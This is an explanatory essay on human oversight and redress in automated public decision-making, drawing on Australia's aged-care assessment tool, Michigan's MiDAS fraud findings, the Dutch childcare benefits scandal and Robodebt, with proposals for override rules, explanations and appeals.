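Opposition politicians say that the government introduced the algorithm without a trial. Aged Care Guide (2026) reported that this emerged at a Senate hearing, as did the fact that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The opposition repeated the claim in The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* (2026), referring to the version of the algorithm now in use.

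The department cited 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Both sides may have their facts right. Trying out the questions can show that assessors understand them and that older people can answer them, but not that the formula turns the answers into the right level of care. The department used the 200,000 assessments to adjust the formula, so a test would need different cases. Nobody seems to have tried the present algorithm with no override in live use, and that combination is what people now complain about.

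Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that the IAT combines 11 validated tools and that their errors compound. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no study has examined how well the combined assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare.

#### What the Ombudsman found

At first, in April 2026, the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, a distinction critics found close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review.

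In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found, according to EconoTimes, that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. Without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme. The commission had called for routes to review, plain-language explanations and publication of business rules and algorithms, and, separately, for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

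The investigation supports the conclusion that the department ran the system badly and left assessors unable to correct it. It doesn't show that the IAT classifies people worse than assessors would, because the Ombudsman did not check whether the classifications were clinically right or estimate how many people the tool had classified wrongly.

#### Three ways to restore human judgement

The Senate acted before the Ombudsman reported. In June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool and the assessor's judgement each contributed, and would give people a right to reassessment. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records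 that the bill passed the Senate on 2 July, with the governing Labor Party opposed. It must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In late October, assessors still had no power to override the tool.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising human oversight for contested decisions, which Egan described as a retreat under pressure in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). Clinical delegates could refer complex cases to the department when the tool's outcome did not reflect a person's needs (CareVision, *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments*, 2026). The Senate still backed a motion on 18 August, the day after a critical television investigation, demanding that the government abolish the tool (Australian Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026). Such a motion puts pressure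 on the government but doesn't change the law.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | In which cases | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has underestimated need or priority | Passed the Senate only |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
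| Government's review route | The department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances | Due in January 2027 |

The advantage of the government's route is that a central team sees referrals from the whole country, so it can treat similar exceptions alike and notice if the tool keeps failing people with the same disease. But the staff who could change a result would never have met the person and would rely on the assessor's notes. They would also work for the department that manages the budget and defends the algorithm. If "exceptional" turns out to mean rare, the route will do little for people affected by a common fault.

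The Ombudsman's version gives the decision to someone much closer to the case, but its second ground is too loose for a scheme with a fixed budget. More care is in almost any older person's best interests, so a delegate could use that ground to raise nearly every classification. The Senate bill has a related weakness, because it allows overrides only for underestimates, so they can only increase funding. Parliament could choose to pay for that increase, but if it didn't add money, less would be left for the people still waiting.

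The government has also promised an independent inquiry into how the tool sets classifications and priorities, and expects to publish the findings in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. That inquiry could examine how often the tool is wrong, which the Ombudsman did not examine.

### Why 59 per cent is not the error rate

Until then, the public argument rests largely on the number of reviews people requested. Department officials confirmed 989 requests in the first five months under the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to opposition MP David Batt's page *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198.

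The ban on overrides may itself explain part of the rise. Assessors who disagreed with the earlier tool could adjust its result on the spot, without anyone requesting a review. After November 2025, a formal request was the only way to raise the same disagreement. New rules and months of press coverage probably also led more people to complain. Many more people were unhappy with their results and acted on it, but the rise doesn't measure how much less accurate those results had become.

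By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 reviews. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, according to Aged Care Guide. People withdrew 215 requests, another 102 had no legal standing, and the remaining 65 ended in some other way. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed. These figures cover only decisions that people asked to have reviewed, so they don't show that the tool is wrong more often than it is right.

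The share of reviews that change a result doesn't measure how often a tool is wrong. Suppose a tool classifies 10,000 people and gets 500 of them (5 per cent) wrong. One in five of those 500 asks for a review, which makes 100 requests, and another 60 requests come from people who were classified correctly. Reviewers change 90 of the first group's results and 5 of the second group's, or 59 per cent of the 160. Now suppose the tool gets 2,000 people (20 per cent) wrong, but only one in twenty of them asks for a review. That again makes 100 requests, so if everything else stays the same, reviewers still change 59 per cent of the results they review, even though the tool is wrong four times as often.

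The Australian figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. A reviewer may change a result because the person's health has got worse since the assessment or because the assessor typed in a wrong answer, and neither would be an error in the algorithm. An affirmed result may still be wrong if the rules that bind assessors also stop reviewers from departing from the formula. The totals also don't show whether the 215 people who withdrew had got what they wanted, given up or died.

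To estimate the error rate, the department would have to draw a random sample of completed assessments, including those of people who never complained, and ask two clinicians to classify each person without seeing the tool's answer. When the clinicians disagree, there may be no single right classification, so the department should report how often the tool's answer falls outside the range that both consider reasonable.

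### A rule for overrides

Restoring the button is the easy part. An override rule has to prevent two abuses. Managers can quietly veto their officials' disagreements, for example by requiring an approval that never comes. Officials can also override arbitrarily, as some judges in Virginia did when they showed more leniency to white defendants than to black defendants with the same scores. For the housing supplement, a rule against both might read:

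1. An official may pause any file to ask for more evidence, and need not justify the pause.
2. She may replace the system's output if its data are wrong or out of date, if a relevant fact lies outside what it considers, or if the output conflicts with the by-law.
3. She records which of these grounds applies, the fact she relied on and the document that shows it. An official who confirms a refusal records in one sentence what he checked.
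4. An override that pays a tenant takes effect at once. One that refuses a tenant whom the system would have paid needs a second official's agreement within two days, and otherwise the tenant gets the money.
5. Managers set no target for overrides in either direction and leave them out of staff appraisals.
6. Each month, someone from outside the team looks for patterns in the overrides and reads a sample of the files.

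Experienced officials sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what. A rule that allowed overrides only with stated reasons would waste that ability, which is close to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom. The right to pause lets a caseworker follow up a hunch about Marta's income by asking for her payslips, and the output stands if they show nothing unusual.

The stated grounds don't include a caseworker's opinion that the €1,200 limit is too low or that a tenant seems undeserving. The limit is for the council to decide, and calling a tenant undeserving often hides prejudice. Limiting the grounds should also lead reviewers to change fewer correct outputs, but the city would have to check that they still catch as many errors.

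Writing reasons takes time, and if overriding requires a paragraph but confirming only a click, tired officials will confirm. So the rule also requires a sentence when someone confirms a refusal, and the city has to include the writing time in its estimate of minutes per case. Language models have also made reasons easier to fake, because they can produce a convincing paragraph in seconds. The reference to a document is therefore more useful than the prose, since a second official can open the payslip and check whether it shows two pay dates.

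The fourth point treats the two kinds of override differently because the council considers a wrongful refusal the worse mistake. An agency that makes decisions about surgery or detention would need a different default. Whatever default an agency chooses, an unanswered request should have a fixed result, or a supervisor can block an override by ignoring the request.

The monthly check can find faults in the system as well as in the staff. Suppose officials override 60 refusals in a month and 41 of the notes mention four-weekly pay. The city should then amend the by-law or the software, because other tenants with the same pay pattern had caseworkers who missed it. Suppose instead that one caseworker overrides 9 of 100 refusals in one district and 2 of 100 in another. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the files may differ or the gap may be chance. A colleague could decide the same 200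 files without seeing the tenants' names and addresses or the first caseworker's decisions. If the colleague finds good grounds for overriding about as often in both districts, the city should ask the first caseworker to explain the difference.

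## Giving people notice, reasons and an appeal that works

If the caseworker and the monthly check both miss Marta's pay dates, only she can still point them out. She then has to get through six steps, any of which can fail.

1. She learns that the city has refused her and that a system played a part. This fails if the notice sits in an online account she never opens.
2. She receives reasons that tell her what to dispute. "You do not meet the income requirement" gives her nothing to check.
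3. The city corrects any wrong data. The correction won't last if the payroll register supplies the old figure again next month.
4. She keeps the supplement while she waits. Winning in June doesn't help much if her landlord evicted her in April.
5. She reaches someone who can change the result, and not an unanswered helpline or a reviewer who has to apply the same formula.
6. The city finds other tenants with the same problem. If it treats her appeal as a single case, it will go on refusing them.

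### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, all six steps failed for thousands of people. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a rule-based system that made automated decisions about benefit fraud. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*).

One of the system's rules spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven. The software would assign him $500 a week and treat those seven reports as false. Averaging would help Marta, but it was wrong in Michigan, where benefits depended on what people earned each week. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

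The software then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account, but the agency sent no email or letter about it. Because MiDAS searched six years of old claims, many of the accounts belonged to people who no longer claimed benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, anyone who didn't answer within ten days, or who picked certain answers, received a finding of intentional fraud by default.

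Benefits stopped at once. The agency demanded repayment with interest and penalties of up to 400 per cent, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, adds that the system penalised some people who had never received the benefits in question. The agency's letters did not explain the facts behind the finding and often went to the wrong address. People had thirty days to appeal, but most found out too late, and the agency left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered. Much of this account comes from claimants' lawsuits, but the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the software's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

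The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a review of about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, and by August 2017 it had reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent. It reversed 85 per cent of those the software had made alone. Human involvement went with fewer mistakes, but the agency still reversed 44 per cent of the findings in which staff had played some part.

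Some people lost their homes, and the state charged 186 people with crimes but later dropped the charges. Gilman gives two totals for bankruptcies, more than a thousand and over 11,000, so the number is uncertain.

The administrative law judges who heard appeals saw the problem early. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". But agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official of the hearings system, who pressured those judges. The agency kept making automated findings until 2015.

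A federal lawsuit settled in early 2017 probably did the most good. The agency agreed to have a person review every fraud allegation, and a lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Michigan's legislature also required human involvement that year, and the state refunded $20.8 million.

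A refund doesn't compensate someone for a lost house, so other claimants sued the state for damages in 2015. They argued that the agency had violated their right to due process, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages for it. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

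Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement left out many of the people the agency had wrongly accused. It covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, because Michigan law gave people six months to bring such a claim. Someone whose wages the agency first seized in 2014 would therefore have got nothing, even if they had learned of the accusation too late to appeal. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the lawyers identified about 8,100 eligible people. About 3,200 joined, which works out at $6,250 each before legal fees.

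### Citron's technological due process

Five years before MiDAS began, the American law professor Danielle Citron explained in *Technological Due Process* why ordinary legal protections would not prevent failures like these. American agencies traditionally gave a person notice and a hearing when deciding her case, and consulted the public when making a rule for everybody. An automated system combines the two tasks, usually without the safeguards of either. Programmers change a rule when they translate it into code, and the code then decides each case. Michigan's averaging formula worked as a new rule about who counted as a fraudster, but the public had no opportunity to debate it.

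Citron also expected hearings to lose much of their value, because hearing officers tend to assume that computers are right. The judges in Michigan did not assume this, so it isn't inevitable. Her argument about cost is stronger. To decide how much procedure a person is due, American courts weigh the person's interest and the risk of error against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge €40,000 to find the fault in the city's software, and Marta's appeal concerns €250. No court would order the city to pay for that. But if the same fault has cost 1,000 tenants €250 each, they could recover €250,000 with the expert's report, and courts that consider one case at a time will keep refusing to order it.

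Citron therefore recommends that officials check the quality of the system rather than wait for a claimant to expose its faults. She also objects to systems that lack audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. Without these records, a judge can't tell what went wrong.

### Reasons that Marta can use

Much of Europe's current law on giving reasons comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. A phone company had refused the contract to a woman called CK because an automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and it disclosed a score that showed very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

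The Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The credit agency could not meet this duty by sending her a formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A city therefore can't refuse every request by saying that the formula belongs to its supplier.

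Explanations differ in how much they help. The city could write to Marta in any of these ways:

| Kind of explanation | Text of the letter |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | "Our software compares each tenant's monthly income, as employers report it, with the limit in article 4 of the by-law." |
| Main factors in this case | "We refused your claim because your income in May was €2,000, which is above the €1,200 limit. Your employer reported payments of €1,000 on 1 May and €1,000 on 29 May." |
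| What would have changed the result | "We would have paid you if only one of these two payments had fallen in May." |

The description would read the same for every tenant. It might help a councillor who wants to know how the system works, but it can't show Marta a mistake in her own case. The main factors let her compare the city's figures with her payslips. If she also knows what would have changed the result, she can see that the pay dates decided it and appeal on that point.

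However, a statement about what would have changed the result can be true but useless. The city could also have written, "We would have paid you if you had earned €800 less," and Marta might have asked for fewer shifts. When several such statements are true, the city should choose one about a fact that may be wrong or that the system may have misread. Choosing well is harder with a scoring model that combines fifty facts, so the city should test whether its letters help people spot mistakes.

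The right that CK relied on applies only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decision support, if the system is on the Act's high-risk list. As quoted in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the article lets an affected person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But an introductory note to the Act refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). A city might therefore argue that the right doesn't apply to a score its officials considered along with other evidence.

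It is unclear whether people can use Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation, yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for systems on the high-risk list until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The right may therefore have applied since August, or it may have no effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The regulation also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, so the Act might give a person a right to an explanation before it requires anyone to tell her that such a system was used. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

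Marta may not be able to use either right. The AI Act probably doesn't cover software that only applies rules people wrote, and the city could say that a caseworker made the decision, even though he had only ninety seconds. French law goes further. Since 2016, public bodies have had to explain on request how an algorithm contributed to a decision about a person, even if an official made it.

### Correcting the record and keeping the money

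Reasons help only if someone corrects the mistake they reveal, and the correction has to reach everyone who received the wrong data. In Michigan, the fraud findings appeared in employers' background checks and damaged people's credit. Some of those affected were still failing credit checks years later (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A city should record where it sends each finding so it can send the correction to the same places.

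People also need money while they wait. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. In the ruling that Justia summarises, a federal appeals court held that this right was already clearly established when MiDAS cut people off. According to Gilman, Michigan has agreed to pay $55 million to settle a separate lawsuit on behalf of people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were resolved.

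Continuing payments during an appeal also costs money. Suppose the supplement is €250 a month, an appeal takes three months, and 60 of every 100 tenants who appeal are entitled to the money. If the city stops all 100 payments, it withholds €45,000 from entitled tenants. If it continues them, it pays €30,000 to tenants who aren't entitled and will have to repay it. Marta's council considers wrongful refusals the worse mistake, so it should continue the payments, but let tenants decline them if they fear the debt. First-time applicants have no payment to continue, so they need a provisional payment or a very quick decision.

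### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, many parents did challenge the decisions against them, but for years the courts upheld those decisions.

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of day care, up to about 90 per cent for low earners. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model helped officials decide, and they checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model gave higher risk scores to parents without Dutch nationality, and that officials were not told why a case had scored highly. The model caused only some of the harm, because investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected the agency that had arranged their childcare.

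The worst damage came next, when the tax authority treated the allowance as all or nothing. If a family had received €9,000 but could prove only €800 of the €1,000 it should have paid towards childcare itself, the authority might demand back the whole €9,000. Gilman describes how parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why officials suspected them or which document was missing.

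Parents first had to file an objection with the tax authority itself, and often waited a long time for a decision. If they lost, they could go to court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. The Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that parents could keep the share of the allowance that matched the costs they had paid. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had followed the strict line for too long. The judges had the power to help these parents, but they applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. Citron had worried that hearing officers would trust the computer too much, whereas the Dutch judges trusted the authority's reading of the law.

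According to Gilman, the tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents, and in 94 per cent of cases the government could not show that they had meant to do wrong. More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into foster care, although that figure doesn't show how many would have gone there anyway. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Redress has been slow. The government promised victims payments of €30,000, but these came late, and many families' debts grew while they waited. Parents who had lost more than that had to apply separately and once again carry the burden of proof. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

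### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Even a fair appeals process may correct few mistakes if few people use it. Suppose a city refuses 10,000 tenants' claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5 per cent of the wrongly refused tenants appeal, and 80 per cent of those 50 appeals succeed, the city corrects 40 mistakes and leaves 960 in place. A manager who saw only that 40 of 10,000 refusals had been reversed might wrongly conclude that the system was nearly perfect.

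Better appeal hearings would hardly change this. If all 50 tenants won, 950 mistakes would still stand. The appeal rate matters more, but it is hard to raise because tenants can drop out at several steps. Suppose half of the wrongly refused tenants read the letter in time, half of those realise that it is wrong, half of those think they could win, and 40 per cent of those send in the form, so that 5 per cent appeal. If the city wrote a letter so clear that everyone who read it recognised the mistake, the appeal rate would double to 10 per cent, and 920 mistakes would still stand.

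Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to older Americans, and often require approval before treatment. The health-policy research group KFF found that in 2023 these insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged. The insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered.

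As with the Australian aged-care reviews, the success rate of these appeals is not the error rate for all refusals. If even one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be about 280,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the roughly 300,000 refusals overturned on appeal. KFF's figures show how rarely people appeal, but they don't show how accurate AI is, because they include refusals by people as well as software.

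### Helping people who don't appeal

Critics object that appeals put the burden on the people least able to carry it. Someone who has just lost her income has to understand a legal letter, find documents and meet a deadline, often while looking for work. The Michigan and Dutch cases both support this objection. It is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but they are still worth keeping because a tenant may know a fact that isn't in any file.

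One remedy is automatic review, in which officials check refusals without waiting for anyone to complain. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of wrongful refusals and wrongly changes 3 per cent of correct ones. At 12 minutes for each of the city's 10,000 refusals, the job takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one official's working year. She corrects 400 mistakes, ten times as many as the appeals did, and approves 270 tenants who don't qualify. Michigan reviewed old fraud findings in this way, and the review helped far more people than individual appeals had.

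Advocates can help more people appeal. If they raised the appeal rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the city would correct 200 mistakes instead of 40. Advocates may also notice a pattern of mistakes before the agency does. Michigan's legal aid offices received a flood of calls from accused people soon after MiDAS started. But Gilman notes that Americans accused of benefit fraud have no right to a free lawyer in administrative proceedings, even though prosecutors can later use the finding against them. Language models can now explain a refusal letter and draft an appeal in minutes, which should help people who suspect a mistake but not those who never saw the letter.

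A group challenge can correct the same mistake for thousands of people, but how well it works depends heavily on its form. In the case behind the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a judge refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected. The few remaining claimants had been offered more chances to respond than most of the accused, and they lost against two agency supervisors. Two of the system's contractors paid them a total of $180,000. In the $20 million settlement, people had to join to get any money, and only about 40 per cent of those eligible did. The agency's own review of old findings worked better because accused people didn't have to apply.

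A city can do the same without a lawsuit. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should record whether the cause was specific to that tenant or lay in a rule, a data source or the software. After Marta's appeal, the city could search the payroll data for every refused tenant with two pay dates in one month, pay them and write to explain why. If four-weekly pay caused 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, her appeal would lead the city to correct all of them. The city can run that search only if it has kept the data and the version of the rules it used for each refusal.

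## Making a person or body answerable for the decision

Marta could win her appeal and get her money without anyone at the city having to explain why it refused her. Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor that has to justify what it did and a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. Calling the city accountable therefore means little unless it is clear who must answer, to whom, for what, from which records and with what possible consequences.

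| Who answers | To whom | For what | From which records | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or alderman | Parliament or council | The aim, the law and the choice to use a system | Proposals and legal advice | Loss of office |
| Agency | Courts, ombudsman, claimants | Lawfulness, testing and repair | Test results, versions of the rules, case logs | Court orders, compensation |
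| Frontline official | Her manager | What she did with the time, evidence and power she had | Her notes on the file | Retraining, discipline |
| Supplier | The agency, sometimes a court | Whether the software does what the contract says | Code, change history, defect reports | Damages, loss of the contract |
| Auditor | Parliament or council, and the public | Whether the check was thorough and independent | Working papers | Loss of the role |

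The official answers for much less than the agency does. It is fair to ask the caseworker who refused Marta why he never requested a payslip, but he didn't write the rule about monthly income or decide that each file should take ninety seconds.

### How responsibility slips away

Many people contributed to the decision to refuse Marta. Councillors voted for the limit, a lawyer drafted the by-law, an analyst turned it into a specification, the supplier coded it, a manager set the workload and the caseworker clicked to confirm the refusal. Each can truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Each person can still be held responsible for what they knew and could have changed, but an outsider needs records to find out what that was.

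Suppliers may keep those records secret. In Houston, Texas, the school district used a private company's statistical scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss, and the company treated its formula as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district couldn't check the scores either, so it couldn't explain the dismissals that relied on them.

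Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system that person could hardly control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where investigators first blamed operators who had been misled about a valve by a light on the control panel.

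A caseworker with a "confirm" button could easily be blamed for a system's errors that they had little power to prevent. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people but doesn't specify what the human can see or change. They cite Green's warning that human-in-the-loop policies let agencies "shirk accountability".

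### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but both conditions also apply to a benefits office.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The city can test this by changing one fact at a time. If it moves Marta's pay date by two days and keeps her annual pay the same, the software switches from granting her help with the rent to refusing it. Her need for that help hasn't changed, so the system fails the condition.

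The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The caseworker doesn't qualify, because nobody told him how the software treats four-weekly pay. An analyst who knew about the problem but thought it was the supplier's responsibility would meet only half of the condition.

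Requiring a system to track human reasons does not settle whose reasons should count. The supplier tuned the city's queue to recover money, and the system tracked his reasons very well. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised the same problem on a national scale.

### How Robodebt made debts

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used simple automation that applied fixed arithmetic and did not learn from data. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the legislation.

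The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software instead took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, DHS asked for an explanation, and if none came it demanded money. Some of the income dated back to 2010–11, so people needed old payslips to defend themselves. Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) says that before Robodebt, DHS staff examined the most suspicious cases by hand and could ask employers for details.

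As in Michigan, averaging made truthful reports look false. A man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging spreads his pay over the whole year, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. He owes nothing, but if the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), he appears to owe A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt's 10 per cent "recovery fee" raises that to A$6,435. Averaging also understates his income while he was working, but he wasn't claiming benefits then, so that error can't offset the false debt.

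DHS had reason to expect this. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That figure appears in a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### Who knew

In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that said the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal reached a cabinet committee in March, and the committee approved it. The proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

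Colleen Taylor, a frontline compliance officer, also told her superiors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of DHS in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that the department's head had failed to engage with her concerns.

That same month, after weeks of public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff without mentioning the 2014 advice. They then obtained a second opinion that defended averaging as a "last resort", and eventually sent the Ombudsman both opinions, falsely explaining that DHS had adjusted its plan to meet the earlier concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments cited the report to defend the scheme.

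In 2017, DHS began requiring a manual step before the system could use averaging to calculate a debt. But a debt calculated with an unlawful formula is unlawful whether a person or software applies the formula.

The Royal Commission identified the beginning of 2017 as when the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), DHS had carried out 220,439 income reviews under the first version of the scheme and went on to carry out another 928,751 under the later versions. About four in five reviews therefore came after the government should have known to stop.

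### Why losing in the tribunal changed nothing

People could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. Kyrou, a judge who headed the tribunal when he gave his account, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In one of the 431, from March 2017, Terry Carney held that averaging could not legally prove a debt.

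These decisions had no wider effect, for three reasons. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't cite them. Each decision bound DHS only in that one case, and DHS went on averaging other people's income. DHS also never appealed to the next tier, which usually published its rulings. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to appeal one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

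A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and a senior panel can issue guidance that other members have to consider. Kyrou is confident that these measures would stop another Robodebt. They should make it harder for an agency to hide a series of defeats, but the agency can still settle an awkward case before the panel rules.

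Court cases brought in 2019 by two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, ended the scheme. By then, an outside law firm had given DSS draft advice against averaging, which DSS had left unfinalised for months. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed in September that averaging was unlawful, and the government stopped relying on it in November, almost five years after the first warning.

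### Who answered for it, and when

According to Mortgage Business, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Ministers had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

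Claimants got their refunds first. Compensation for the harm took longer, and most of it depended on evidence that the Royal Commission uncovered. A class action ended in a settlement in 2020. Lawyers reopened the case after the Commission showed what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved that settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the number of recipients at roughly 125,000, so an equal split would give each A$3,800. Parliament had to pass a special law in September 2026 so that the money wouldn't count against their benefits.

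The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a power to discipline former agency heads. It could compel evidence, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Two years earlier, the judge in the first class action had seen little evidence that anyone actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and had favoured a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

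Consequences for individuals came last. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could punish only those who still worked for the government. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an investigation under a deputy commissioner began in April 2025.

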